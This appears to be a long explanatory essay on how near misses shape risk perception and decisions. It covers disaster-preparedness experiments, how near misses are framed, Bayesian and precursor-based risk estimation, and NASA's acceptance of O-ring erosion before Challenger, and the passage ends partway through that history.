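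An earlier result from the same game is a reason for caution about small samples. In 2016, Newell, Rakow and colleagues reported that players who saw disasters in every village took more risk overall than players who saw only those in their own. This looked a little like a near-miss effect for distant disasters. As Liang and colleagues explain, a registered replication with 242 participants failed to find the predicted increase. (The groups in the two original experiments had 120 people between them.)

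### Hurricanes Bertha and Fran

Studies of real storms avoid some of the problems of scenarios and games, because people who get the decision wrong can lose their homes or their lives. In 1996, Hurricane Bertha threatened South Carolina but struck North Carolina, and Hurricane Fran approached later that year. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied whether people in South Carolina were less willing to evacuate for Fran after leaving unnecessarily for Bertha. According to Dillon's summary of their 1998 paper, they found no evidence of this "cry wolf" effect, and the evacuations for Bertha played only a minor role in people's decisions about Fran.

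This is reassuring for officials who worry about ordering too many evacuations. It is weaker evidence against the near-miss effect, because the people who left for Bertha had gone to some trouble and learned that leaving was unnecessary. People who stay through a storm unharmed learn instead that staying worked, which seems more likely to encourage them to stay again. A study of unnecessary evacuations provides little evidence about the effect of that lesson.

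Field studies also have trouble finding the right comparison. Researchers can't observe how the same coast would have responded to Fran in 1996 without Bertha. People who left for Bertha may be people who would leave for any storm, which could hide a modest reduction in their willingness to leave for Fran. Dillon stresses that people combine their experience of earlier storms with the characteristics of the current one, and a strong enough storm could persuade nearly everyone to leave, whatever happened last time.

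Dillon notes that people's preparations also depend partly on the decisions of those around them, and suggests studying groups in which a near miss has reassured some members and alarmed others. Experiments in which participants read a scenario alone leave out the influence of neighbours. In a real evacuation, seeing the family next door pack their car might matter more than remembering a storm that missed.

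### Why do the results differ?

Visible damage probably explains much of the difference between the hurricane scenarios and the game. The near misses that made people less careful were those where nothing bad seemed to happen. Every near miss in the game left blackened houses in the player's own village, so it was closer to the near misses with salient negative information, which did not reassure people in the same way. This is consistent with the 2015 experiment, where the harmless near miss was the one whose result differed from the others.

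Damage changed how often players moved only when it was close, and black squares in a distant village had no detectable effect. People might therefore react differently to a real hurricane that turns out to sea, leaving no visible damage, than to one that destroys the next town, even if both had the same chance of hitting their own home. I would be more cautious about applying this to floods, where nearby damage may be evidence of the risk to a particular house.

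The studies also measured different things, so their findings may not conflict. Dillon and Tinsley compared people who had near-miss information with people who did not. Liang and colleagues compared the same players before and after a near miss, and measured how often they moved rather than how much risk they took. Players might have moved more often after a near miss and still accepted more risk than they would have without knowing about it.

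Timing could also matter. The game measured the reaction in the round right after the black squares appeared. People may be jumpy briefly after a near miss, then grow more comfortable as more rounds pass without trouble. Liang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who choose repeatedly and learn from the results act as if rare losses were less likely than they are. A person making one decision about a hurricane has no later rounds in which to become more relaxed or more worried.

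The effect of living through an event is less clear. Liang and colleagues mention a 2022 Dutch study in which people who experienced a flood in virtual reality spent more on flood insurance in later simulations. This suggests that experience can be more persuasive than description, though the study simulated a flood rather than a narrow escape. In the game, too, being hit had a much larger effect than watching neighbours suffer, although some earlier experiments with simpler choices found that people gave similar weight to their own losses and those they only heard about.

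Hypothetical disasters may also provoke stronger reactions than real ones. Using disaster evacuees and survey respondents, Reinhardt's *Imagining Worse than Reality* compared hypothetical hurricanes with the effects of actual ones and found stronger reactions to the hypothetical hurricanes. The two sets of people may have differed in other ways, since they weren't randomly assigned to experience a hurricane. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the size of the effect in a scenario predicts what people will do in a real storm. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the effect exists, because both groups in Dillon and colleagues' experiments faced the same imaginary hurricane and only one had the near-miss information.

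The game could help settle some of this. In the 2016 research, a third group of players learned only about disasters that hit their own house, so they lived through near misses without knowing it. Researchers could compare how often these players chose a risky village with how often players who could see their neighbours' damage did. This would be much like the rover experiment, but with repeated choices and a little real money. The registered replication had no such group, and Liang and colleagues analysed near misses only among players who could see their neighbours' damage.

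## Which ways of describing a near miss make people more careful?

People are more careful after a near miss if they hear about the harm it almost caused than if they hear only that nothing happened. But the disaster experiments provide little evidence that they are more careful than people told of no near miss. The clearest sign that they are comes from an experiment on computer security.

### Two descriptions of the same storm

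Dillon calls a near miss resilient when people see it as a disaster that did not happen, which makes the system seem safe, and vulnerable when they see it as a disaster that almost happened, which makes the system seem exposed. Most events can be read either way. Saying that the bomb worked as designed makes the Goldsboro crash a resilient near miss, while saying that every switch but one had operated makes it a vulnerable one.

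A vulnerable description of an everyday hazard can also include facts that a resilient one leaves out. Suppose a hurricane brings down a tree on a street. A resilient description might be: "The hurricane passed over the street and nobody was hurt." A vulnerable description might be: "The tree crushed a parked car, and the owner had got out ten minutes earlier." Both are accurate, but only the second mentions the crushed car and the owner's narrow escape. Dillon acknowledges that highlighting possible harm "adds information".

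People who become more careful after reading that a near miss almost ended in disaster may be reacting to the extra facts in the description or to its emphasis. A test of emphasis alone would give everyone the same facts and change only a phrase, such as "the roof held" or "the roof nearly gave way". A fuller account is enough if the extra facts make people more careful, but if the emphasis does, the writer can make readers more or less careful without telling them anything new.

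### Hurricanes, cruises and oil rigs

Tinsley and colleagues tested both readings of a near miss in three settings: a household facing a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise during hurricane season, and a deep-water oil rig. In each, seeing the near miss as a sign of resilience led to riskier decisions, and seeing it as a sign of vulnerability countered that effect.

The variety of settings is useful because being cautious means giving up something different in each. A family that evacuates loses time and money, a passenger who cancels a cruise loses a holiday, and a drilling crew that stops work loses production. If the pattern had appeared only in the hurricane setting, it might have reflected how people feel about leaving home. All three settings are hypothetical, though, so participants who chose to stop drilling did not have to justify the decision to a boss.

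Tinsley and colleagues propose that the description of a near miss changes how dangerous the next hazard seems, which changes what people decide to do. In Dillon's account, this happens through memory, because the next forecast reminds people of a quiet night if the last storm was harmless, or of a crushed car if the storm crushed one.

Optimism may also contribute, since it accounted for at least some of the effect in the 2015 hurricane experiment. A mediation analysis estimates that share by combining two links, one from the near miss to optimism and one from optimism to the decision. In an invented example, if reading about the harmless storm raised optimism by half a point, and each extra point went with a 10-percentage-point drop in the share of people who prepare, optimism would account for a drop of 5 percentage points. If the full drop were 15 percentage points, something else would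 have to explain the other 10.

If a harmless near miss makes people careless by raising their hopes, a vulnerable description might work simply by not raising them. People who read it would then be about as careful as people told of no near miss. If the description also frightens people, it could make them more careful than that. Researchers need to compare these two groups to tell the explanations apart.

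### Does a warning remove the near-miss effect or reverse it?

A vulnerable description can "counter" the near-miss effect in three ways, and only one of them is a reversal. Suppose that 60% of people who hear of no near miss evacuate, compared with 45% of those who hear a resilient description. These are the possible results for a vulnerable description, again with invented numbers:

| Share who evacuate after a vulnerable description | Compared with the resilient group (45%) | Compared with people told of no near miss (60%) | What happened to the near-miss effect |
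| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52% | More careful | Less careful | It shrank |
| 60% | More careful | Equally careful | It disappeared |
| 75% | More careful | More careful | It reversed |

In all three rows, a researcher could truthfully report that the vulnerable description encouraged people to protect themselves, because it did so relative to the resilient description. The comparison with people told nothing matters more to an official deciding whether to mention a near miss at all. In the first row, the official would do better not to mention it. Mentioning it makes no difference in the second row and helps in the third.

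According to Dillon's summary of her group's research, people who see a near miss as a sign of resilience are less likely to protect themselves than people who don't, and people given information that emphasizes vulnerability are more likely to protect themselves than people given information that emphasizes resilience. She does not say that information about vulnerability makes people more careful than no information does. In the 2015 experiment, only the group with the harmless near miss differed from the others, which is consistent with the negative information merely cancelling the reassurance.

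The cautious interpretation is therefore that vulnerable descriptions restore ordinary caution without adding to it. This fits the disaster experiments and is the safer assumption for anyone writing a warning, but it is hard to prove that two groups are equally careful. Suppose 60 out of 100 people evacuate both in the group given a vulnerable description and in the group told nothing. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −14 to +14 percentage points. An experiment of that size could easily miss an extra 10 evacuations per 100 people, which would be enough to make the warning well worth giving.

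### Evidence of extra caution

The best evidence that a near miss can make people more careful, the opposite of the usual near-miss effect, comes from *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas* (Rosoff, Cui and John, 2013). The first experiment varied whether people had a previous near miss and whether their choices were framed as gains or losses. When the choices were framed as gains, people who had a near miss chose the safer option significantly more often than people who had none.

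A plan that saves 60 of 100 files can be described by the 60 it saves (a gain frame) or the 40 it loses (a loss frame). People generally prefer a sure thing when they think about gains and are more willing to gamble when they think about losses. A near miss may push people further in the direction they already favour, though this is speculation. Either way, the wording of the decision can matter as well as the wording of the near miss. A storm warning that lists only what people stand to lose may not produce the reaction that Rosoff and colleagues found.

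After a real near-miss wildfire, residents' perceptions of risk fell significantly, but their intentions to take nine different protective actions rose, according to *Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire*. The study describes the fire as both a "let-down" and a "wake-up call".

This is awkward for the idea that a near miss changes decisions by changing how dangerous things seem, since here danger and action moved in opposite directions. There are several ways to explain it:

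- Residents may have felt safer because they now planned to do something about the risk.
- The fire may have burned vegetation that would have fed the next one, so that the danger really was lower.
- Local officials may have used the fire to tell people what to do, which could raise intentions even if nobody felt more afraid.

Comparing the same community before and after a fire can't separate these explanations. The residents also reported their own plans, and planning to clear brush is easier than clearing it. Still, the result is a reason not to use fear as the only measure of whether people have learned from a near miss.

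A survey of agricultural students in Ireland suggests that people who have had a close call are more alarmed. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter* reports that 106 students, about a quarter of the sample, had a close call on a farm in the past year. The share of them who reported a higher level of perceived risk ranged from 78% for livestock to 91% for general risks to themselves. Among the 58 students who had suffered a severe injury, it was 98% for every type of risk.

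The link between close calls and perceived risk was statistically significant, but the close calls may not have raised the perceived risk. Students who do the most dangerous jobs will have more close calls and also have better reason to think farms are dangerous. Also, a student who was nearly kicked by a cow and thought nothing of it is unlikely to report a close call. A survey about near misses therefore tends to pick up the ones people already saw as warnings and to miss many of those that might have made them complacent.

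This could help explain why field surveys sometimes give more encouraging results than experiments. In an experiment, the researcher decides who hears about the near miss, so the results also include people who would dismiss it.

### What should a warning include?

There is more evidence for mentioning visible damage in a warning than for mentioning how close the event came to disaster or the part luck played. That evidence comes from both the 2015 experiment and the computer game. A report on a near miss should therefore begin with whatever broke, even if the damage was minor.

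Many near misses leave no damage to point to, and for these Dillon's work suggests describing the harm that the event could have caused. For example, "without those trees, the mudslide would have hit the bedroom" states the danger that readers would have to infer from "the mudslide stopped at the trees." This kind of statement needs evidence, because almost any event can be made to sound close to disaster. An engineer should check whether the mud had enough force to reach the house before anyone includes that claim in a warning.

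Saying that luck was involved is probably not enough to make people more careful. Participants in the MIST case were told about the luck but apparently gave it little weight when they rated the manager. A statement such as "The sun's angle saved this spacecraft, and the next one will face a different way" would be more useful because it connects the luck to the next decision.

The experiments do not show which of these elements matters most, because a vulnerable description usually contains several at once. A crushed car, for example, is visible damage and also shows what would have happened to a driver. Researchers could separate the three elements by giving each of eight groups a different combination, from none to all three. A ninth group, told of no near miss, would show whether any combination raises caution above the ordinary level.

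### Where warnings fall short

In the 2011 evacuation study, Dillon concludes that facts about cost and probability may not be enough to make people act, because people with different near-miss experiences judge the same facts differently. For people who have come through a storm unharmed, she suggests adding information about possible harm.

Official warnings met a similar problem after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in northern California. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes earlier research on public responses to aftershock warnings. Residents who had come through the first earthquake without much damage tended to assume that later shocks would also do little harm. They had heard about the danger, but they trusted their own experience more. That may not have been foolish, since a house that survives a large earthquake has shown some strength, but the first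 shock can also weaken a building in ways its owner can't see.

A warning given before the event could avoid some of this, because people would not yet have a comforting memory to weigh against it. For a project on communicating about near misses, Dillon-Merrill (the Dillon of the earlier studies), Shiffman and Tinsley developed "risk inoculation" messages and tested them against control conditions. In psychology, inoculation generally means preparing people for a misleading argument before they meet it. An inoculation message for a hurricane might read, "This storm could still miss us. If it does, the next one will be just as dangerous."

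The project also aimed to reduce disproportionate fear and dread. Someone who evacuates for every tropical storm will spend a lot of money and may eventually stop listening to warnings. A vulnerable description would also fail if it made people too cautious, and researchers can't detect that just by counting how many people take precautions. They also need to ask whether the precautions were worth their cost.

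### Why do people read the same event differently?

In most of these experiments, the researchers choose the description, but in real life people often supply their own. Dillon, Tinsley and Burns (2014) therefore examined how people come to see an event as resilient or vulnerable, and how that interpretation affects their sense of risk and their preparations, in *Near‐Misses and Future Disaster Preparedness*. The same researchers studied failed attacks in *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* (2014).

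If a terrorist bomb does not go off, one person may conclude that terrorists are incompetent, and another that somebody got a bomb past security. Both could be right, because they are judging different parts of the system. A warning can direct attention to security by describing how the bomb got through. Unlike a hurricane, an attacker may also learn from the near miss and build a better bomb.

When people choose their own interpretation of a near miss, its effect is harder to identify. A person who sees a failed bombing as a narrow escape may then avoid crowds, but may have been anxious about crowds beforehand. Experiments that assign the description at random avoid this problem, because anxious people are equally likely to end up in either group. However, these experiments can't show which interpretation a person would have reached unprompted.

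Some people may lean consistently towards seeing near misses as successes or as warnings. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* treats near-miss appraisal as a trait that a questionnaire can measure. Item response theory estimates a person's position on a hidden scale from the pattern of their answers. "Polytomous" means each question has more than two possible answers, such as "not alarmed", "somewhat alarmed" and "very alarmed".

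In a widely used model of this kind, which Fumiko Samejima published in 1969, the probability of giving a particular answer or a stronger one is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(t − b)))

Here t is the person's position on the trait, b is the position at which that probability reaches 50%, and a is how sharply the question separates people. Suppose a higher t means a greater tendency to find near misses alarming, and a question has a = 1.5 and b = 0.5. A person of average tendency (t = 0) has a 32% chance of answering "somewhat alarmed" or stronger, and someone one unit higher (t = 1) has a 68% chance. Researchers can combine many such questions to distinguish a person's general tendency from their reaction to one story.

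Measuring the tendency well would not by itself show that it is fixed. To count as a trait in the usual sense, it should be reasonably stable over time and carry over from one hazard to another, and it is not obvious that it meets these conditions. For example, a driver might correctly credit their own skill for avoiding a collision and luck for avoiding a flood.

Individual differences also limit what a better description can achieve. Suppose that, of 100 households, 40 would evacuate and 30 would stay whatever they heard, while the other 30 could be persuaded to leave. Even a perfect description could raise the share that evacuates only from 40% to 70%. Averages can also hide opposite reactions. If a vivid warning persuades 15 households to leave, but 5 that would have left stay because they think it is scaremongering, an experiment that reports only group averages will show a gain of 10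 households.

Researchers could test whether vulnerable descriptions mostly affect people who already find near misses alarming by measuring that tendency first and then assigning the descriptions at random. If so, the descriptions will do little for the people whom a harmless escape is most likely to reassure. Such a study would also need to account for gender, because Rosoff and colleagues found that women were more likely than men to choose the safe response.

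## When is it reasonable to feel safer after a near miss?

It is reasonable to feel safer after a near miss if you learn more from it about how well a system copes with trouble than about how often trouble occurs. People who already know how often something goes wrong, but not how often that ends in disaster, can take some comfort from a harmless case. People who did not expect the trouble should often be more worried. Participants in the rover and evacuation experiments had figures for the risk, so the near miss gave them little reason to change their minds.

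### Why two sensible people can disagree

Suppose a safety engineer at a chemical plant knows from industry records that one stuck valve in 50 causes an explosion. If a valve at her plant sticks twice as often this year as last year, she should conclude that an explosion is about twice as likely.

The operators have never seen those records. They have seen the valve stick 40 times without an explosion, and each time is some evidence that a stuck valve is not very dangerous. When the engineer reports the next case as a warning, they may take it as further evidence that the plant can run safely with a stuck valve. They are reasoning sensibly from what they know, so she would do better to show them the records first.

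The nuclear and chemical industries have tended to take the engineer's view. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, links their study of near accidents to a long-standing engineering assumption that only chance separates a near accident from an accident. She traces this assumption to Heinrich's 1931 work. It implies that near accidents are a sample of the same events that cause accidents.

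The engineer worries because frequent sticking shows that the valve is unreliable, not because a plant with many near misses is "due" for an explosion. The engineer would worry just as much if there had been an explosion yesterday.

### What one near miss does to the risk

Let a be the chance that something goes wrong on a run, such as a flight or a day's production, and let q be the chance that such a problem ends in disaster. The risk of disaster on a run is a × q. The engineer is sure of q and learns about a, while the operators mostly learn about q.

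Bayesian updating gives more weight to the values of a and q that made the near miss more likely. Write E for the average of the values someone considers possible and Var for their variance, a measure of how spread out they are. If what the person believes about a is independent of what they believe about q, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Before the near miss, the expected risk is E(a) × E(q).
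2. A near miss happens when something goes wrong and disaster does not follow, which has probability a × (1 − q). One part of this depends only on a and the other only on q, so we can update them separately.
3. Each value of a gains weight in proportion to a, so the new average is E(a²) / E(a). Since E(a²) = E(a)² + Var(a), this equals E(a) × [1 + Var(a)/E(a)²].
4. Each value of q gains weight in proportion to 1 − q, so the new average is [E(q) − E(q²)] / [1 − E(q)]. Replacing E(q²) with E(q)² + Var(q) turns this into E(q) × [1 − Var(q)/(E(q)(1 − E(q)))].

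Multiplying the two new averages gives the expected risk after the near miss:

new risk = old risk × [1 + Var(a)/E(a)²] × [1 − Var(q)/(E(q)(1 − E(q)))]

The first bracket is never below 1 and the second is never above 1. A near miss therefore raises the estimate of how often things go wrong and lowers the estimate of how often that ends in disaster, and the larger change determines whether the overall risk rises or falls. The risk can only rise if the person is certain of q, because the second bracket then equals 1, and it can only fall if they are certain of a.

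Beta distributions can put numbers on this. Beta(1,99) describes someone who thinks a is probably small, with an average of 1/(1+99), or 1%. Each run on which something goes wrong adds one to the first number, and each trouble-free run adds one to the second. Beta(1,1) describes someone who finds every value of q from 0 to 100% equally plausible, with an average of 50%.

Someone who starts with both beliefs has an expected risk of 1% × 50%, or 0.50%. After one near miss, their belief about a becomes Beta(2,99), with an average of 1.98%, and their belief about q becomes Beta(1,2), with an average of 33%. The expected risk rises to 0.66%, even though the system survived.

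Other starting beliefs give different answers:

| What the person believes beforehand | Risk before | Risk after one near miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsure of both: a ~ Beta(1,99), q ~ Beta(1,1) | 0.50% | 0.66% |
| Sure of q: a ~ Beta(1,99), q = 50% | 0.50% | 0.99% |
| Fairly sure of a: a ~ Beta(10,990), q ~ Beta(1,1) | 0.50% | 0.37% |
| The fault occurs on every run: a = 1, q ~ Beta(1,1) | 50% | 33% |

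The top row shows that uncertainty about how often a fault ends in disaster is not enough to make a harmless fault reassuring, because the fault may also be more common than anyone thought. The operators' argument is stronger if they already have a good idea of how often the valve sticks.

Under the beliefs in the top row, a trouble-free run would lower the risk very slightly, to 0.495%, so it is a mistake to treat a near miss like a trouble-free run. But in the third row, the near miss is better news than a trouble-free run, which would not test q. Rating a near miss as a success is therefore not always wrong as a judgement about the system, though it still gives the manager credit for luck.

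### Many near misses without a disaster

Grilo (2024), in *Catastrophes in high risk years become less likely*, splits the risk in the same way and follows it over many years. He supposes that a high-risk year has either a 50% or a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe. Twenty high-risk years without a catastrophe are about 375,000 times as likely if the chance is 5% as if it is 50%.

He also concludes that a long series of near misses is evidence that they did not come very close to disaster. If each had come close, one of them would probably have ended in disaster by now.

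The overall risk can still be higher than it would have been with fewer near misses. With the starting beliefs in the top row of the table and 100 runs without a disaster, Grilo's formula gives a risk of 0.25% with no near misses, 0.33% with one and 0.46% with ten. All three are below the original 0.50% because 100 runs without a disaster are reassuring in themselves. The risk cannot be more than twice what it would have been with no near misses, however many of those runs were near misses.

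So a person who has seen ten near misses and no disaster in 100 runs has reason to feel safer than before the runs, but less safe than someone at a similar plant that had 100 runs and no near misses.

### The risk can fall and still be too high

If a fault occurs on every run and people start with no idea how dangerous it is, ten harmless runs reduce the expected risk from 50% to about 8%. After n harmless runs, the expected risk is 1/(n + 2), so it takes 98 of them to reach 1%. Few people would board an aircraft with even a 1% chance of crashing.

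The risk also adds up over a programme. After those ten harmless runs, the chance of at least one disaster in the next ten is 48%, so a manager who is right to feel safer than before the first run can still be badly wrong to approve ten more.

If the eleventh run ends in disaster, the estimate for the twelfth rises from 8% to 15%. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) derives the rule for this case and points out that a single failure rules out the hypothesis that the system never fails. Someone who had concluded from ten harmless runs that disaster was impossible would have to abandon that belief rather than just update a probability.

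These numbers depend heavily on people starting with no idea about q. If their initial estimate of q instead averages 5%, described by Beta(1,19), one harmless case lowers the average only to about 4.8%. A single lucky escape from a disaster that people already consider unlikely is therefore weak evidence that the risk is lower.

*Quantitative system risk assessment from incomplete data with belief networks* (2019) analyses a case in which experts' starting opinions affected the risk estimate. Five of the European Space Agency's ATV cargo spacecraft re-entered the atmosphere without exploding. The experts' earlier opinions had implied about a 17% chance of an explosion, and the five re-entries lowered the average estimate to 10%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 25%. The uncertainty increased because the re-entries did not fit well with what the experts had expected. These re-entries weren't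 necessarily near misses, but they show how little five good results can establish.

A uniform starting distribution may seem arbitrary, since an engineer usually knows something about q, even if they can't specify a whole distribution. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial statement of what the engineer believes. An engineer might be 90% confident that the chance of a robot going from an unsafe state to catastrophic failure is below 1 in 1,000, without specifying how the other 10% is distributed.

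The most pessimistic belief that fits this statement starts with an expected q of about 10%, because the robot might be certain to fail if the engineer is wrong. If we find the most pessimistic belief again after each set of results, the expected q falls to 2.7% after one harmless case and about 0.5% after ten. Harmless cases quickly rule out the worst possibilities, but even after ten, the expected q is still several times the engineer's 1 in 1,000.

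*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* makes a similar point about a much larger danger. Before the RHIC particle collider opened in New York, physicists considered whether it might create strangelets, hypothetical particles that could set off a catastrophe. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon throughout its history, and if such collisions were nearly certain to be catastrophic, the Moon's chance of surviving would be about e^(−10,000), or practically zero. But if the probability of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, the Moon would have about a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival therefore rules out a high probability of catastrophe, but not a small one that would still be far too large to accept.

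### When the next run is different

The formula assumes that q stays the same from one run to the next, which is often false. *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) notes that a safety system's probability of failure generally differs between normal and accident conditions. For example, a sprinkler that works in every monthly test may fail in a fire that cuts off its power.

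Suppose a fault has been harmless on ten runs in mild weather, and the next run is in a storm. Someone who is sure that weather makes no difference should put q at 8%. Someone who thinks the mild runs teach nothing about storms should leave it at 50%. If the two possibilities seem equally likely, the answer is 29%, more than three times what the ten runs suggest on their own. (Cold weather mattered in this way for the O-ring seals on the Space Shuttle.)

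Copulas do the same thing more flexibly. They join separate probability distributions into one and specify how closely those distributions are related. Evidence from normal operation can then change the estimate for an emergency without being treated as if it came from an emergency.

Bad conditions can make trouble both more common and more dangerous. Suppose half of all runs are calm, with a 1% chance of trouble (a) and a 10% chance that trouble ends in disaster (q), and half are stormy, with a = 19% and q = 90%. The averages are 10% and 50%, which multiply to a risk of 5%. The real average risk is 8.6%, because most of the trouble occurs when it is most likely to end in disaster. An organisation that estimates the two averages separately and multiplies them will underestimate the risk.

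The formula also ignores how near the near miss was. Imagine three safety barriers, each with an unknown chance of failing that could be anything from 0 to 100%. If these chances are independent, all three barriers will fail together 12.5% of the time on average. Suppose there is then an incident without a disaster, and the barriers are tested in order until one holds:

| What happened | Expected q afterwards |
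| --- | --- |
| The first barrier held | 8.3% |
| The first failed and the second held | 11.1% |
| The first two failed and the third held | 14.8% |

So when only the last barrier holds, the near miss should raise q, even though the system "worked". Someone who records all three incidents as harmless loses this information. The bottom row is roughly McNamara's view of Goldsboro, where every switch but one had operated. But the real switches went through the same crash, so their failures were not independent, and these figures do not apply to that bomb.

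Engineers also have good reason to feel safer, regardless of luck, if they find the cause of a near miss and fix it. The old record then becomes less useful because the system has changed, a point the paper on robots makes about redesign and catastrophic failures. A harmless event can also weaken a system by wearing out a part needed for the next run.

### How engineers estimate accidents that have not happened

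Engineers use near misses to estimate the frequency of accidents that are too rare to count. They divide a possible accident into steps and estimate the probability of each. An event that forms the first part of this sequence is called a precursor. On an offshore oil rig, precursors of a blowout include leaks, sudden flows of fluid into the well and failures of the equipment that should seal it.

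Suppose a group of reactors has operated for a total of 500 reactor-years without core damage. In that time they had 20 minor precursors, each with an estimated 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage, and two serious ones with a 1 in 100 chance each. Adding these probabilities gives 0.04 expected accidents in 500 reactor-years, or about one in 12,500 reactor-years, whereas counting accidents alone would give an estimate of zero.

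Vicki Bier and Ali Mosleh wrote an early treatment of precursor analysis in 1991. In *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, Bier and Yi (1995) used a simulation to compare several of these estimators. Researchers set the true accident rate in a simulation, so they can check which method comes closest to it, whereas checking against real reactors might take centuries.

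Khakzad, Khan and Paltrinieri (2014), in *On the application of near accident data to risk analysis*, combine precursor data with a hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Such methods estimate a separate accident rate for each plant, using data from similar plants as well as its own. This helps when a plant has had too few incidents to estimate its rate from its own data alone, but it may make an unusually dangerous plant look safer than it is.

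Operators who have watched a valve stick 40 times don't have to estimate q only from how those cases ended. In precursor analysis, engineers can also test the equipment that stands between a stuck valve and an explosion. But the result is only as good as the estimates that go into it. If the 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 figures for the reactors are ten times too low, so is the final answer.

Estimating *a* can also be harder than it looks. Tamuz describes NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports from pilots and others in American aviation. Pilots who report a possible violation get limited immunity from penalties, so some reports are filed mainly for protection. Tamuz warns that changes in the number of reports don't reliably indicate changes in safety. If reports double because an airline encouraged its pilots to file them, an analyst who took the count at face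 value would wrongly double the estimate of *a*.

Individual reports can still be valuable. The system's analysts noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even though they were following at the prescribed distance. This was strong evidence that the prescribed distance was too short, even without an exact count. According to Tamuz, the information did not reach the right officials, who took no corrective action until after several accidents.

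Working backward from accidents can make anomalies seem more dangerous than they are. Blandford and May, in *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, write that severe nuclear accidents often result from earlier anomalies and incidents. That is a good reason to study anomalies, but it doesn't show how dangerous a typical one is. If there were ten accidents and nine followed an anomaly, but there were 900 anomalies in all, only 1% of anomalies led to an accident. An investigator who starts with the accidents may never look at the 891 anomalies that didn't lead to one.

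### Did the people in the experiments have a reason to feel safer?

Dillon and Tinsley considered Bayesian updating among several alternative explanations for the near-miss effect, but the people who felt safer did not necessarily think failure was less likely. If people took more risk because they had sensibly concluded that failure was less likely, there would be no bias to explain.

This is evidence against Bayesian updating as the main explanation, because updating affects decisions by changing the estimated probability. Someone who drives the rover because a crash now seems less likely should give a lower estimate when asked how likely a crash is.

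But people may have updated even if their figure stays the same, because a rise in a can cancel out a fall in q. If someone starts with a ~ Beta(2,198) and q ~ Beta(1,1), a near miss leaves their expected risk almost unchanged at 0.50%. That estimate would still give them no reason to take more risk on the next run.

The evacuation study is a clearer case because participants were told the probability of damage. If they believed it, they could learn nothing useful about the next storm from the earlier one. Dillon and colleagues describe the lower perception of risk after a near miss as inappropriate "from a normative perspective", meaning by the standard of how people should judge. That seems right for these participants, but less so for a real homeowner who has never seen a good estimate.

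Participants could reasonably have doubted the figure they were given. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) argues that a report's probability of catastrophe holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a report gives a probability of one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is wrong, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

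Doubt of this kind doesn't justify much extra confidence after one near miss. Suppose officials say that a storm has a 20% chance of damaging a house. A resident is 90% sure they are right but sees a 10% chance that the true figure is only 5%. The resident's expected risk is 18.5% before any storm and about 18.3% after one harmless storm. A change that small should matter only to someone who was already close to undecided. The resident might also suspect that the official figure is too low, and could then reasonably remain more worried than the officials even after the storm.

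The rover experiments are a little harder to judge, because the near-miss group read about the near misses in addition to the failure data. If the data already included those events, giving them extra weight would count them twice. If the near misses were new evidence, some updating was reasonable, but the right amount depends on how much evidence the data already contained.

Kirshner provides another reason to doubt that people were simply updating. In one study, he prompted some participants to think concretely and others to think abstractly before they rated a manager responsible for a near miss. The concrete thinkers gave higher ratings. Bayes' rule gives the same answer however abstractly someone is thinking, so updating alone can't explain the difference. Kirshner found that thinking concretely or abstractly also affected people's decisions about natural disasters.

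## Do organisations tolerate more risk as near misses accumulate?

NASA tolerated more risk as near misses accumulated before both of its Space Shuttle disasters. It accepted increasing damage to the seals on the Shuttle's boosters before losing Challenger in 1986, and it came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem before losing Columbia in 2003. It is much harder to say how common this is, because investigators rarely examine the files of organisations that never have a disaster.

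### O-ring erosion before Challenger

Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the segments of the Shuttle's solid rocket boosters, the second as a backup for the first. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in 1986 that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

Some of the tolerance for this fault came before the Shuttle had flown, and so before any near misses in flight. In a 1977 test, the joint opened slightly under pressure, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable", and a memo he wrote in January 1978 warned of gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". Thiokol didn't think the test showed a serious problem.

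After the second Shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found one booster O-ring eroded to a depth of 0.053 inches. They never found deeper damage on a main O-ring in the field joints, which connect the booster's segments. NASA did not mention the erosion at the senior review before the next flight, and its Marshall Space Flight Center did not enter it in its problem-tracking system.

In December 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that the backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened. They moved the joint from "Criticality 1R", which meant that it had a backup, to "Criticality 1", which meant that a single failure could destroy the Shuttle and kill the crew. NASA's own rules required a backup, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. (The official who signed it denied any connection with the launch.)

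Two more rings came back eroded in February 1984. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. Because of that 5% margin, Marshall recorded that the erosion was "not a constraint to future launches". Senior managers approved the next flight knowing that more erosion might occur.

In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, inspectors found that hot gas had got past a main ring in a field joint. Thiokol told Marshall that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". The reasons given at the senior review for accepting it included the joint's redundancy, although the joint had officially stopped being classed as redundant two years earlier.

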